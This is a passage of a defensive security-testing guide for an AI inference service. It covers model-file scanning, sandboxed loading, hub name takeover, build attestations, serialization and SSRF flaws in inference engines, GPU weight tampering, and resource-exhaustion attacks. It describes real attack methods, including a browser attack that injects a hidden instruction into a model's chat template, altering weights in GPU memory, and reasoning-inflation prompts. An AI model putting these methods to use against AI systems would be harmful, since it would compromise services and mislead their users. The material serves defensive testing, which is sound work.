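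The company can keep a scanner as an extra filter, but the registry must reject any file that causes a scanner error. Liu and colleagues found nine ways to make scanners crash or stop on a malicious file, seven of which got past every scanner. Testers should submit a malformed file and confirm that the registry rejects it.

### Loading a model in a sandbox

ModelTracer's results in the table support testing an unfamiliar model by loading it and watching what it does. Testers have to do this on an isolated machine with no real credentials and no route to the company's network. They place fake passwords and keys on the machine, send all outgoing connections to a recorder, and log the files that the model's processes open and the programs they start. The model fails the test if it tries to read a fake key, contact an outside address or launch a shell.

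The sandbox needs the same packages as production, because a model exploiting the Transformers flaw would load without incident if the kernels package were missing. Testers also have to use the model after loading it, because the SGLang code ran only when a request reached a particular address. They should send requests to every address the engine offers, including ones the gateway blocks, and try long conversations and tool calls.

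Malicious code can also wait until it is outside the sandbox. One of Pradhan and colleagues' examples checks for signs of a virtual machine before it acts. Running the test on the same kind of hardware as production makes the sandbox harder to recognise, but a test of any length can't rule out a delayed attack. A model that passes should still run in production with few permissions and no internet access.

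### Taking over a hub account

A hub identifies a model by an account name followed by a model name. If the developer of the base model renames or deletes its account, and the hub lets somebody else register the old name, the new owner can upload a different model at the address the company's scripts still use.

Testers first collect every hub name in the company's code, configuration files and documentation. They check whether each account still exists and whether the hub silently redirects an old name to a new one. To see whether the hub lets an old name be reused, they can create an account, upload a harmless model, rename or delete the account, and try to register the old name from a second account. They should not try to register anyone else's old name, since that would be a takeover.

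Testers also check how the company responds. They change the address in a test deployment to a repository they control, which holds harmless files with the same names. A deployment that pins a commit and file hashes should stop, because the substitute matches neither. One that copies models only from the internal registry should never contact the hub.

Attackers can succeed with a convincing new name and do not need to reuse an old one. Pluto Security reports that the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It contained a program that stole passwords and SSH keys. Victims had to run a script themselves, so the download count does not equal the number of infections, but the case shows that popularity is a poor reason to approve a model.

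### Signatures, build attestations and bills of materials

A digital signature proves that somebody who held a particular private key signed exactly these bytes. It identifies the origin of a file as long as the key is safe and the company knows whose key it is. It does not show how the file will behave. If a developer unknowingly signs a model that contains a backdoor, the signature will still be valid.

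LiteLLM began signing its container images after the March attack. Its maintainers recommend taking the public key from a fixed commit instead of a release tag. A tag's security depends on the repository's protection rules, and an attacker who got past them could replace both the image and the tagged key that customers use to check it.

The company's signature check should reject each of these:

- a file with no signature;
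- a file with a valid signature from an unknown key;
- an altered file with the original signature attached;
- an old, vulnerable release with a genuine signature, offered as an update.

The last case often needs a separate rule about versions, because the signature itself is correct.

A build attestation is a signed record of the source code, build system and settings used to make a package. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, a project that defines widely used levels of build security, explains what this record can prove. At Level 2, a hosted build service signs the record, which stops an impostor from claiming that a package came from someone else's repository. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and store signing secrets where the builds cannot access them.

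An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, shows why the difference matters. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that this took six minutes. They did it in four steps:

1. They proposed a code change from their own copy of the project, and an unsafe setting ran their code with the project's permissions.
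2. That code planted malicious files in a cache shared between builds.
3. The project's real release process later loaded the cache.
4. The planted code read an identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

Every attestation was valid and named the correct repository, build service and release process. According to SLSA, the build service met only Level 2, although several reports described the packages as having Level 3 attestations. SLSA adds that the separation required at Level 3 would have prevented the cache from being poisoned. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral. It reached Grafana Labs the same day, according to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*.

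A company that checked the TanStack attestations against the expected builder would have accepted the packages. A better clue was that both release runs had failed, yet packages had appeared during them. SLSA suggests an alert for this mismatch. It also describes independent rebuilding, in which another party compiles the same source on its own machines. If the build is reproducible, tampering shows up as a difference between the two packages.

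Attestations would have been more useful against the LiteLLM attack, because the attackers skipped the project's normal release process and uploaded altered versions directly to PyPI. A customer who required an attestation from the normal process could have rejected those versions. But LiteLLM adopted PyPI's attestation system only after the March attack, so customers had no attestation to require at the time. The example company should list which of its suppliers provide attestations, then test its own check with a package built from an unapproved copy of the source. The check should refuse the package even though its attestation is genuine.

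A bill of materials lists the components in a product. For software it names packages and versions; for a model it can also name the base model, training data, adapters and tokenizer. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include both kinds among the defences against supply-chain attackers. The list shows only what its author recorded, and a signature on it confirms who the author was. A tester can check the list's accuracy by looking for a few of the running server's components in the list, then looking for a few of the list's entries on the server.

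It is mainly useful when somebody announces an attack. Testers can rehearse this by naming one package and version, such as LiteLLM 1.82.7, and timing how long the company takes to find every machine that has it. The search should cover build machines and engineers' laptops, since the LiteLLM malware stole credentials from any computer that installed it.

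## How do you test the inference server and the hardware beneath it?

The inference engine may have flaws even if every file it opens on the example server matches its approved hash. Four weaknesses recur in these engines: unpacking untrusted objects from internal messages, decoding images and video with code that has memory errors, fetching web addresses without checking them, and leaving administrative interfaces open. Other server software has the same problems, but an attacker who takes over an inference engine may be able to read every customer's prompts and adapter.

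### Messages between the engine's own processes

An engine that spreads a model over several GPUs or machines has to pass messages between processes, and many engines do this with a messaging library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version has a function, recv_pyobj, that receives a message and unpacks it with pickle, the format that can run code when a program opens it. Anyone who can send a message to a channel that the engine reads this way may therefore be able to run code on the server.

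Oligo Security found this pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, on a channel that required no credentials. Its researchers then found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from one project to another, and SGLang's vulnerable file began with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ in a report that The Hacker News (2025) covered that November, when two projects still had no complete fix.

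| Project | CVE | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default, May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on the sender, May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, June 2025 |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fixes |
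| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | No fix |

Replacing pickle with JSON or msgpack removes the cause of the vulnerability, because pickle can run code when it unpacks a message, while these formats carry plain data. NVIDIA's HMAC check rejects messages from anyone who lacks a shared secret key. But if the processes still unpack messages with pickle, an attacker who controls one process with the key could take over the others.

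The access an attacker needs also differs between projects. For vLLM, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) describes an attacker who already controls the main machine of a multi-machine deployment and uses the flaw to reach the others. Someone who can redirect traffic on the same network could also exploit it. Severity scores don't capture such differences well. The Hacker News gives two scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3, so whether a company that urgently patches only flaws above 7 would rush this fix depends on which score it uses.

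The example company has a single server, so the multi-machine route doesn't apply, but testers should still check the engine's channels:

1. List every port on which the engine's processes listen, and the network interfaces from which they accept connections. Oligo warns against the setting "tcp://*", which opens a channel on all of them.
2. Try to connect from each place where an attacker might start, especially the code runner. ZeroMQ begins every connection with recognisable bytes, so a scanner can identify it on any port.
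3. Search the engine and its installed packages for recv_pyobj, and for other code that uses pickle on network data.
4. On an isolated copy, send a damaged pickle message without credentials, and trace what the receiving process does.

The process fails the test if it tries to unpack the damaged message, because it should have rejected the sender first. The testers should also send a valid message from an approved process to confirm that the channel was working.

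### Images and video

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), which reproduces the February advisory, describes two flaws in vLLM that together let an attacker take control of a server by sending it a link to a video.

The first was an information leak. When a user sent an invalid image, the image library produced an error message containing a memory address, and vLLM returned the message to the user. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that attackers can't predict where it is. According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight.

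The second flaw was in video decoding. vLLM used OpenCV, an image-processing library that bundles FFmpeg. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that FFmpeg's JPEG2000 decoder stores brightness in a large area of memory and colour in smaller ones. A video file could make the decoder write brightness data into a colour area without checking that it would fit. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, including addresses the program would later use to decide what code to run.

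An attacker needed only network access to a vLLM server running a video model. A default installation required no API key, and even with a key enabled, one route processed the video before checking the key. The flaw was present from version 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1 fixed it by removing memory addresses from error messages and updating OpenCV.

GitLab lists deployments without a video model as unaffected, so the example company should be safe from this flaw. Testers can confirm this by sending the engine a link to a harmless video on their own machine. The engine should reject the request, and their machine should log no connection from it. The document search still needs testing, because PDF files can contain JPEG2000 images.

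Testers look for leaks by sending damaged images and searching every reply for anything resembling a memory address. They look for memory errors by fuzzing the decoder on an isolated copy built with a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program when it writes outside its allotted space. Without the checker, an overflow can corrupt memory without crashing the program, and the test would pass.

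Fuzzing will not find every flaw in a large decoder, so the company should also limit what a compromised decoder could do. It can run the decoder as a separate process with few permissions. Testers then run a harmless program with the same permissions and check that it cannot read an adapter or open an outside connection.

### Addresses that the server fetches

Some engines accept a web address in place of an image and fetch the image themselves. If they do not check the address, a user can make the server contact machines that only the server can reach, which is called server-side request forgery. LMDeploy, a serving toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory, had this flaw. Its image loader "fetches arbitrary URLs without validating internal/private IP addresses", according to the maintainers' advisory quoted in The Hacker News (2026).

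The security company Sysdig set up a decoy server running a vulnerable version. Its *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) records the first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. Several were attempts to find cloud credentials, a Redis data store and a MySQL database through the image loader. Another was meant to make the server contact an outside address, which would have confirmed that the flaw worked. The attacker also read the server's description of its interface and tried an administrative command.

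The maintainers had published the advisory on LMDeploy's GitHub page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig counts the 12.5 hours from the later listing because advisories on project pages are hard to search for. A company that followed the LMDeploy page directly would have had three more days to update.

Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time, so the attacker probably worked from the advisory itself. One attacker on one decoy doesn't show how many real servers were attacked, but it is enough reason to consider a monthly scan too slow for an engine that outsiders can reach. The company can repeat its tampered-package rehearsal with an old advisory, this time measuring how long it takes until staff have installed the fix on a test copy.

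Testers check for the flaw by placing programs that record incoming connections on the server itself, another internal machine and an outside machine they own. They then submit an image address pointing to each one. They repeat the test with an outside address that redirects to an internal one, and with an ordinary-looking domain name that points to an internal machine, because checking only the written address would miss both. The server fails if it contacts any internal recording program, even if the user receives only an error message.

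Sysdig recommends allowing inference servers to connect only to model storage and logging services. It considers requiring IMDSv2, the newer version of Amazon's metadata service, the most valuable control for this flaw. IMDSv2 releases credentials only to a program that has first obtained a token, and LMDeploy's image loader could not send the kind of request that obtains one. Testers should check that the older version is off.

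Sysdig also advises alerting whenever an inference process connects to an internal address, because Sysdig expects no such connections in normal operation. Some inference engines use these connections between their own processes, so the company running the server should first record normal traffic and exclude those connections from the alert.

### Administrative interfaces left open

The administrative command in the LMDeploy attack disconnects one engine from another, and in the affected versions it needed no password by default. The attacker would have needed a connected engine's identifier to do any damage, but guessing or finding one may be easier than breaking into the server.

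A server meant only for one person's machine can still be open to attack. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents in sandboxes, can use the model server Ollama on the same computer. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* reports that a malicious web page could reach that server and alter its model. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-65105, on 25 August.

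The attacker needed somebody on the victim's computer to open the page. Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from reading data from another. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* explains that the attacker got around this by pointing a domain name first to the attacker's server and then to the victim's own computer, so the browser treated both as the same site. Ollama was listening on all network interfaces and, in that setting, did not check which domain name the request used. The page could then read the model's chat template and add a hidden instruction to it. A hash check at startup would have missed this change because the template was altered while the server was running.

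Testers can list the server's administrative endpoints from its code, documentation and API specification. On an isolated copy, they send each one a request without credentials from every starting point in the scope. They repeat the requests from a browser on an engineer's laptop, and with an unfamiliar domain name in the request. The server should refuse every time. The testers then compare the loaded adapters, chat template and settings with a record made beforehand, because a server can return an error after carrying out a command.

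### What automated scanners can and cannot find

A scanner first identifies which software is running. It sends harmless requests to each open port and compares the replies with stored signatures, such as the wording of a particular page. It then tries to read the version number and looks up known flaws for that version.

General-purpose scanners often lack signatures for AI software because their databases predate it. Yang and colleagues built AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent framework, partly to fill this gap. Its infrastructure scanner has more than 1,400 rules covering over 75 AI components. The researchers describe false positives as near zero for flaws that the rules cover, but this doesn't measure how many flaws the rules miss.

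The framework uses fixed rules only for infrastructure. For tools, a language model reads the code and descriptions for flaws that no signature could describe. A third module sends a running agent questions over several turns, and a fourth applies more than 26 attack methods to the model itself.

The infrastructure scanner labels findings as verified, version-based or inferred. The company should confirm version-based and inferred findings before it reports them as exploitable. It should also run its own checks where the scanner finds nothing, because version matching can mislead in either direction:

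| Situation | Likely result of a version scan | Check that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang with the ShadowMQ flaw, November 2025 | Nothing, because the flaw had no CVE | Search for pickle on network channels |
| Updated vLLM, but an old video decoder in another program | No warning for vLLM | Find the version of the decoder that each program loads |
| Current engine with an open administrative address | Nothing | Request the address without credentials |
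| vLLM 0.14.0 serving only a text model | A warning for CVE-2026-22778 | Send a video link and confirm that the engine refuses it |

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* states that the vLLM flaw depends on a second flaw, CVE-2025-9951, in the JPEG2000 decoder. A scan that lists only Python packages might report vLLM and OpenCV but miss the copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV. Red Hat also names three of its products that the flaw can affect, including Red Hat AI Inference Server. A company that knows the server only by its product name might not realise that the server runs vLLM. Testers should therefore look inside each container image and list the libraries that the running processes have loaded.

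A version scan doesn't detect open access, which is a particularly serious omission. Yang and colleagues argue that the worst risks for AI services often come from missing authentication and leaked credentials, which can affect a fully updated server. A version scan also won't find an undiscovered flaw that valid requests trigger only when they arrive together.

### Changing a model after it has loaded

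An attacker may also change the model in memory, below the level that most software scanners examine. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, CNN, 29 October 2026) describes the security company Eclypsium's research into this kind of attack. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) names NVIDIA as its partner in the demonstration.

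*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes how Eclypsium used NVIDIA equipment to show that remotely altering a model's weights could raise the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. An altered model also advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would notice nothing. It considers other hardware vulnerable too.

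The attack takes place after the usual checks. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's term for the problem, an "integrity gap" between the approved file and the model in memory. The attacker must already control a component with enough rights to change that memory, and the minute presumably doesn't include the time needed to gain that control. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) identifies the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target.

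This assumption makes the attack less alarming than it appeared in the headlines, because someone with full control of a server could already read its prompts or replace its answers. The attack is still worth testing for because it leaves the model file unchanged, so hash checks on the file would pass. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protection blocks them.

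Testers can check for the gap on an isolated server. They load the approved model, use administrator rights to change a small block of weights in GPU memory, and leave the engine running. The test passes if the responsible team receives an alert within a time the company set in advance. Many companies will probably fail, since ordinary monitoring does not examine weights after loading.

The company could hash the weights in GPU memory at regular intervals to detect changes. The engine divides the weights among the GPUs and may rearrange them, so the company has to compare the results with hashes recorded after a trusted load rather than with the file's hash. An attacker could still change the weights after one check and restore them before the next, or use control of the operating system to report a false hash.

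Asking the model a fixed set of questions is a weaker check, because an attacker who altered only the advice about chest pain might leave every test answer unchanged.

### GPU memory isolation

Some memory attacks need fewer rights. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring rows. Tom's Hardware reported that one version, GPUHammer, cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. GPUHammer is mainly a risk where several users run their own programs on the same GPU.

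Turning on error-correcting code (ECC), as NVIDIA advised, is no longer sufficient for some cards. ECC stores extra bits to detect and repair small memory errors, but The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack that works with ECC on. The attack affects workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory, and the researchers used it on the RTX A6000 to gain full administrator rights over the host computer. This result does not show whether data-centre GPUs such as the H100 are vulnerable, because they use a different type of memory.

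In the example deployment, customers send text and never run their own GPU programs. The code runner could be an exception, so testers should have it run a harmless program that lists the available GPUs, which should find none. On the server, they should also confirm that ECC is on and that a simulated rise in memory errors produces an alert.

Testers should also check whether one program can read data that another has left in GPU memory. The first program fills GPU memory with a recognisable pattern and exits. A second program, running under a different user account, requests GPU memory and searches it for the pattern. The system fails the test if the second program finds any part of the pattern. Testers repeat this many times, because the second program may not receive the memory the first one used.

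The protection that NVIDIA mentioned needs a separate test. On many servers, a component called an IOMMU limits which parts of main memory each device may read or change. Testers check that the IOMMU is on after a restart. They can then install a purpose-built test card in a spare server and use it to try to read a marked area of memory that the card has no permission to use.

### Firmware and attestation

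Firmware is the software built into hardware such as the motherboard, GPUs and network cards. It can start before the operating system, so security programs that run later may fail to detect malicious firmware.

Testers list the firmware on every device in the server and compare each copy with one from the manufacturer. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a commercial product that checks firmware against a database of more than 15 million known good copies. Whatever product the company uses, testers should try it on a spare server. They install an older, genuine version of the firmware and check that the product reports the change. They then try to install a copy with one altered byte, which the device should reject because the manufacturer's signature no longer matches. Testers need a way to recover the server in case the device accepts the altered copy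 and stops working.

A compromised device could give false information about its own firmware. Attestation addresses this by having the device produce signed evidence of its identity and state. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* sets out three requirements: the manufacturer vouches for each device's identity before shipping it, the device can sign statements in a standard format, and a verifier checks those statements against a policy. The identity check also helps against counterfeit chips, which *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) lists among the hardware risks to AI systems.

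The company could encrypt its adapters and release the key only to a server that passes attestation. Testers would then send the verifier:

- a valid statement from a device the company does not own;
- a genuine statement recorded the day before;
- a statement from the correct device with outdated firmware;
- a statement with one altered byte.

The oracle is whether the server receives the key. A verifier may log a failed check correctly while another program releases the key anyway.

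The testers should then repeat the GPU memory test on a server that has passed attestation. If the signed statement covers only the firmware and startup software, it will remain valid after the weights change. In that case, the company would also need memory protection or a check on the running weights.

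## How do you test for resource exhaustion and interference between users?

The example company's customers share four GPUs, so one customer's requests can slow another's or, if the engine has a fault, change another's answers. An attacker needs only a valid account and requests that the service permits. OWASP calls the wider problem "unbounded consumption" and placed it tenth in its 2025 list of the ten main risks to language-model applications (*LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*). It is sixth in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) based that edition partly on thousands of real incidents.

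### Why similar requests differ in cost

A gateway that counts only requests treats a one-line question and a 300-page contract the same. The engine must process the whole input before it produces the first token of an answer, then do another round of work for every further token. A reasoning model also writes out intermediate steps, and the user can't easily predict how many. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even a sum like 2+3 can set off long, repetitive reasoning. If the model calls a tool, it runs again on the result.

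Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of one request as:

cost ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

Here κ is the average cost of a token. The researchers trained a model to write short puzzles that provoke long reasoning. The prompts averaged 60 tokens and the responses averaged 17,096, about 287 times the input.

Long requests also take up GPU memory for as long as they run. For every token, the KV cache stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in each layer of the model. Each layer keeps several such pairs, called key-value heads. The memory per token is:

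2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

Suppose the example model has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Each token then takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB. A request of 131,072 tokens takes 40 GiB, spread over the four GPUs.

If the engine is allowed to use 90% of each 80-gigabyte GPU, and the weights take 35 gigabytes on each, at most 148 gigabytes remain for the cache across four GPUs.

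| Tokens per request, input and output | Cache per request | Requests that fit at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.6 GiB | 225 |
| 16,384 | 5 GiB | 27 |
| 131,072 | 40 GiB | 3 |

Three very long requests could therefore take nearly all the memory that would otherwise serve 225 short ones.

### What the measured attacks achieve

Researchers have found several ways to make a model run longer. The figures below for OverThink, ThinkTrap and AutoDoS come from a survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026).

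| Attack | Method | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb | Short puzzles | 6–7 times the tokens of ordinary questions |
| OverThink | Decoy problems in text the model retrieves | Up to 46 times the reasoning cost |
| ThinkTrap | Prompts that prolong reasoning | 50–100 times the tokens |
| AutoDoS | Prompts built up as a tree of subtasks | More than 250 times the delay |
| Tool loop | A tool server that keeps asking for another call | Up to 658 times the output tokens |

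These multiples can't be used to rank the attacks because they start from different baselines. In tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, AutoDoS prompts averaged 5,215 tokens and the outputs were only 2.2 times as long. OverThink is especially relevant to the example company because an outsider could plant a decoy problem in a document that the search tool later retrieves.

The tool loop comes from *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which changed only the text that a tool server shows to the model. The server kept reporting that the job was in progress and requested a long argument with each new call, then finally returned the correct result. On one model, the average output rose from 87 tokens per query to 57,255. Across six models and two sets of tasks, 76% to 96% of the attacked queries used the extra tokens and still ended with a correct answer, so a test that checks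 only the answer would miss the attack. Capping each reply at M tokens doesn't cap the total, because a task with n calls can use n × M tokens.

It is less clear whether this hurts other users. In a simulation by Liu, Wang and colleagues, hostile prompts made up 10% of requests but took 64.3% of computing time when replies could reach 32,000 tokens, and ordinary users' throughput fell by half. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, hostile prompts took 27.4%. But the simulation exaggerates the effect, because its server handled one request at a time, while real engines process many together.

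*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the vLLM engine with batching on. Even when half to three quarters of requests were hostile, ordinary users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for the first token. The engine admits a new request whenever another finishes, so a long answer takes up one place in the batch without holding up the rest.

This protection fails once the KV cache is full. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, so a request that needs more memory than is free delays the smaller requests behind it. vLLM may also pause a running request, discard its cache and recompute it later. Wang and colleagues filled the cache with long outputs, then sent short requests to keep it full. The average wait for a first token rose from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds on one model and from 0.13 to 97.83 seconds on another.

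Wang and colleagues' results for the older attacks are mixed, although they call those attacks "largely ineffective". One older method raised the average wait on a third model from 0.08 to 13.29 seconds, more than their new attack did with plain-text prompts. Long outputs seem to do little harm to other users while memory is free, but a great deal once it runs out. A load test that never fills the cache therefore can't show that the service is safe.

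### Safeguards for the test

These tests can cause the outage or bill they are meant to prevent. Before it starts, AppSec Labs, a security-testing company, requires explicit permission, an agreed spending ceiling and a non-production environment with its own budget. A separate login to the production server would not be enough, because the test would still use memory that customers need.

The cloud account or gateway should enforce the ceiling, since a faulty test script could overrun a limit it enforces on itself. The testers should first set the ceiling very low and confirm that it stops their traffic. They also need a named person who can shut the test down, and sandbox versions of any tool that charges per call.

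Testers can save money by shrinking the cache. If the engine is limited to 50% of each GPU's memory in the example server, about 20 gigabytes remain for the cache, enough for roughly 61,000 tokens. Testers have to lower the maximum request length to match, but they can then fill the cache with far fewer requests. They still need one run with the full-size cache, because the point at which users notice a delay may differ.

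### Limits, cancellation and alarms

AppSec Labs looks for limits on input and output length, request rate, the amount of text retrieved and the number of agent steps, applied per request, per user, per period and in total. The tests below check each kind of limit on the example deployment.

| Limit | Test | Result that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Per request | Send an input one token too long, then ask for an output above the cap | The engine processes the input, or the output passes the cap |
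| Per customer | Send many requests at once with several of the customer's keys | Their combined use passes the customer's limit |
| Per period | Use the full allowance just before the period ends, then again just after | The double burst delays other customers beyond the agreed maximum |
| Per task | Connect a test tool that always reports "in progress" | The loop passes its limit on calls, tokens or time |
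| All customers | Have several test customers use their full allowances together | The server runs out of memory or stops answering |

The simultaneous requests matter because a gateway may update its count only after a request finishes, so twenty requests could all pass while the counter still shows room for one.

OWASP's *Input threats* recommends setting limits per user and across all users, and logging every breach. For agents, it recommends that containers, gateways or the orchestration layer enforce hard quotas, because an agent can't be relied on to limit itself. It also shows how to judge a rate limit by how long an attack would take. At one request a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 requests takes about 167 hours. That estimate helps with attacks that depend on repeated guessing, but it is little use against resource exhaustion, which may take only three requests.

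Limits reduce the damage without stopping the attack. Zhou and colleagues found that the attack from their tool server usually still succeeded under tight limits, using as much of the allowance as it could. The company should therefore set each limit at an amount it can tolerate losing. Filters are a poor substitute for limits. When Liu, Wang and colleagues tested one model, a prompt filter combined with an output monitor caught only 1.6% of their attacks.

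For each test, the team should record the cost of sending the request and the cost of serving it. At the prices Wang and colleagues use, $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, a 60-token prompt costs 0.003 cents and its 17,096-token output costs 2.6 cents. The team should also record GPU time and peak cache use, because the example company pays for its GPUs even when they are idle, so the first effect of an attack would be lost capacity.

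Cancelling a request should free the resources it was using. Testers start a long answer, close the connection after a few seconds and check that the engine stops generating and releases the memory. They also cancel requests while they are waiting in the queue, while the engine is reading the input and while a tool is running. After a few hundred cancellations, they check that cache use returns to its starting level, because a leak too small to notice after one cancellation could eventually fill the cache.

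Spending alarms need to be tested with small, real charges. The testers set a low threshold on a test account, exceed it, and measure how long it takes for a person to receive the alert and for the spending to stop. If the alarm uses billing data that updates once an hour, a customer or someone with a stolen key can overspend for an hour before anybody knows. The company should also test services that add servers when demand rises, since an overload can increase the bill.

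### Filling the cache on purpose

A saturation test needs at least two test customers. One sends short requests at a steady rate throughout. The other sends longer and longer requests until the cache is full, keeps it full for perhaps 15 minutes, then stops. Testers record how long the first customer waits for the first token, the gaps between later tokens, and any errors. They also record how often the engine pauses requests.

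The average wait can be misleading. In the test by Wang and colleagues where the average reached 11 seconds, the slowest 1% of requests waited about 400 seconds or more. A suitable oracle would therefore cap the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests get a first token. It would also require the wait to return to normal within a set time after the long requests stop.

If the test fails, the most direct fix is to limit how much cache each customer can hold. Wang and colleagues found no such quota in vLLM's default setup. They argue that a quota below the saturation point would stop any one customer from filling the cache alone. The limit should apply across all of a customer's accounts and keys, since someone could spread requests over several. Letting small requests pass a large one in the queue removes much of the waiting but can delay legitimate users who submit long documents.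 Adding GPUs also helped in Wang and colleagues' tests, but they kept the strength of the attack fixed, and a real attacker could increase it.

### GRIEF and faults that depend on timing

Some faults appear only when particular requests overlap. Ordinary fuzzers vary one input at a time, so they rarely produce these overlaps. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF (Greybox Inference Engine Fuzzer), which was built to find such faults and released in May. It is "greybox" because it uses some signals from inside the server, such as memory use and cache events, to decide what to try next.

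GRIEF's input is a trace, a timed list of events such as sending a request, cancelling it, disconnecting or waiting. It changes traces in three ways:

- It moves events in time, so that requests overlap differently.
- It adds, removes or alters events, for example by cancelling a request halfway through.
- It joins parts of different traces. One version of this places a period that fills the cache just before a burst of requests.

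Each request also carries a label for its prompt, and requests with the same label have identical text. GRIEF can therefore run the same text alone, alongside other requests or with a different adapter, and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the engine may be the cause.

After each trace, the first oracle checks for crashes, timeouts, long delays, corrupted answers and memory that the engine never releases. Any of these flags only a possible bug, because a busy server can be slow without one. GRIEF then replays the flagged trace with random token choice switched off.

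If the replay gives a different answer, GRIEF finds the first token that differs. Call the original token y and the replayed one y′. The model gives every possible token a log-probability, the logarithm of its probability, and GRIEF calculates:

Δ = log P(y′) − log P(y)

GRIEF calculates Δ from the replay's probabilities. If y is among the most likely tokens and Δ is below a set tolerance, GRIEF dismisses the case as a near-tie, where rounding alone could have changed the result. For instance, if the two tokens have probabilities of 41% and 40%, Δ is about 0.02. If the replay gives its own token 90% and the original 0.1%, Δ is about 6.8, and rounding is an unlikely explanation.

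Another oracle tracks memory blocks in the KV cache and checks for signs such as two adapters using the same block. It can find a fault before any answer goes wrong. GRIEF reports such a case only if it recurs in at least two thirds of reruns.

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters so that each trace finished quickly. They report 15 vulnerabilities in their abstract but list 13 in their breakdown by type. In both places, they say developers confirmed 10.

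| Type of fault | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 of 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |

### Three failures that GRIEF found

In the first case, one request's cached state corrupts another's answer. The researchers gave a larger, 8-billion-parameter model school maths problems with known answers. They ran each problem under three conditions, ten times each: alone, beside a normal request, and beside a request that triggered the fault. In one problem, a mother receives 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. When the problem ran alone, the model gave the correct total of 87. When it ran beside the trigger, the model left out the 24 and answered 63 every time, in fluent prose and with no error message.

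The paper describes some wrong values as copied from another request, but its replays suggest corruption rather than leaked text, because the affected outputs were identical with each of three unrelated trigger texts. Another printed example is weaker than it looks, because the model repeatedly reached the right answer, 20, but kept rechecking until the output was cut off, and the scoring program took the last number it found, 40. An attacker who can't choose the wrong answer could still do harm if customers act on it. The fault has a public number, CVE-2026-7141, so the company can check whether its engine is affected.

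In the second case, one client slowed everyone else on a vLLM server almost to a stop, using only documented settings and never running more than one request at a time. Before the interference, eight ordinary clients received a first token in a median of 12.1 milliseconds. During the 47 minutes of interference, only 16 of their requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The paper reports the increase in median wait as 1,361 times, although these medians imply about 1,550. Both figures understate the problem because they exclude the requests that received nothing.

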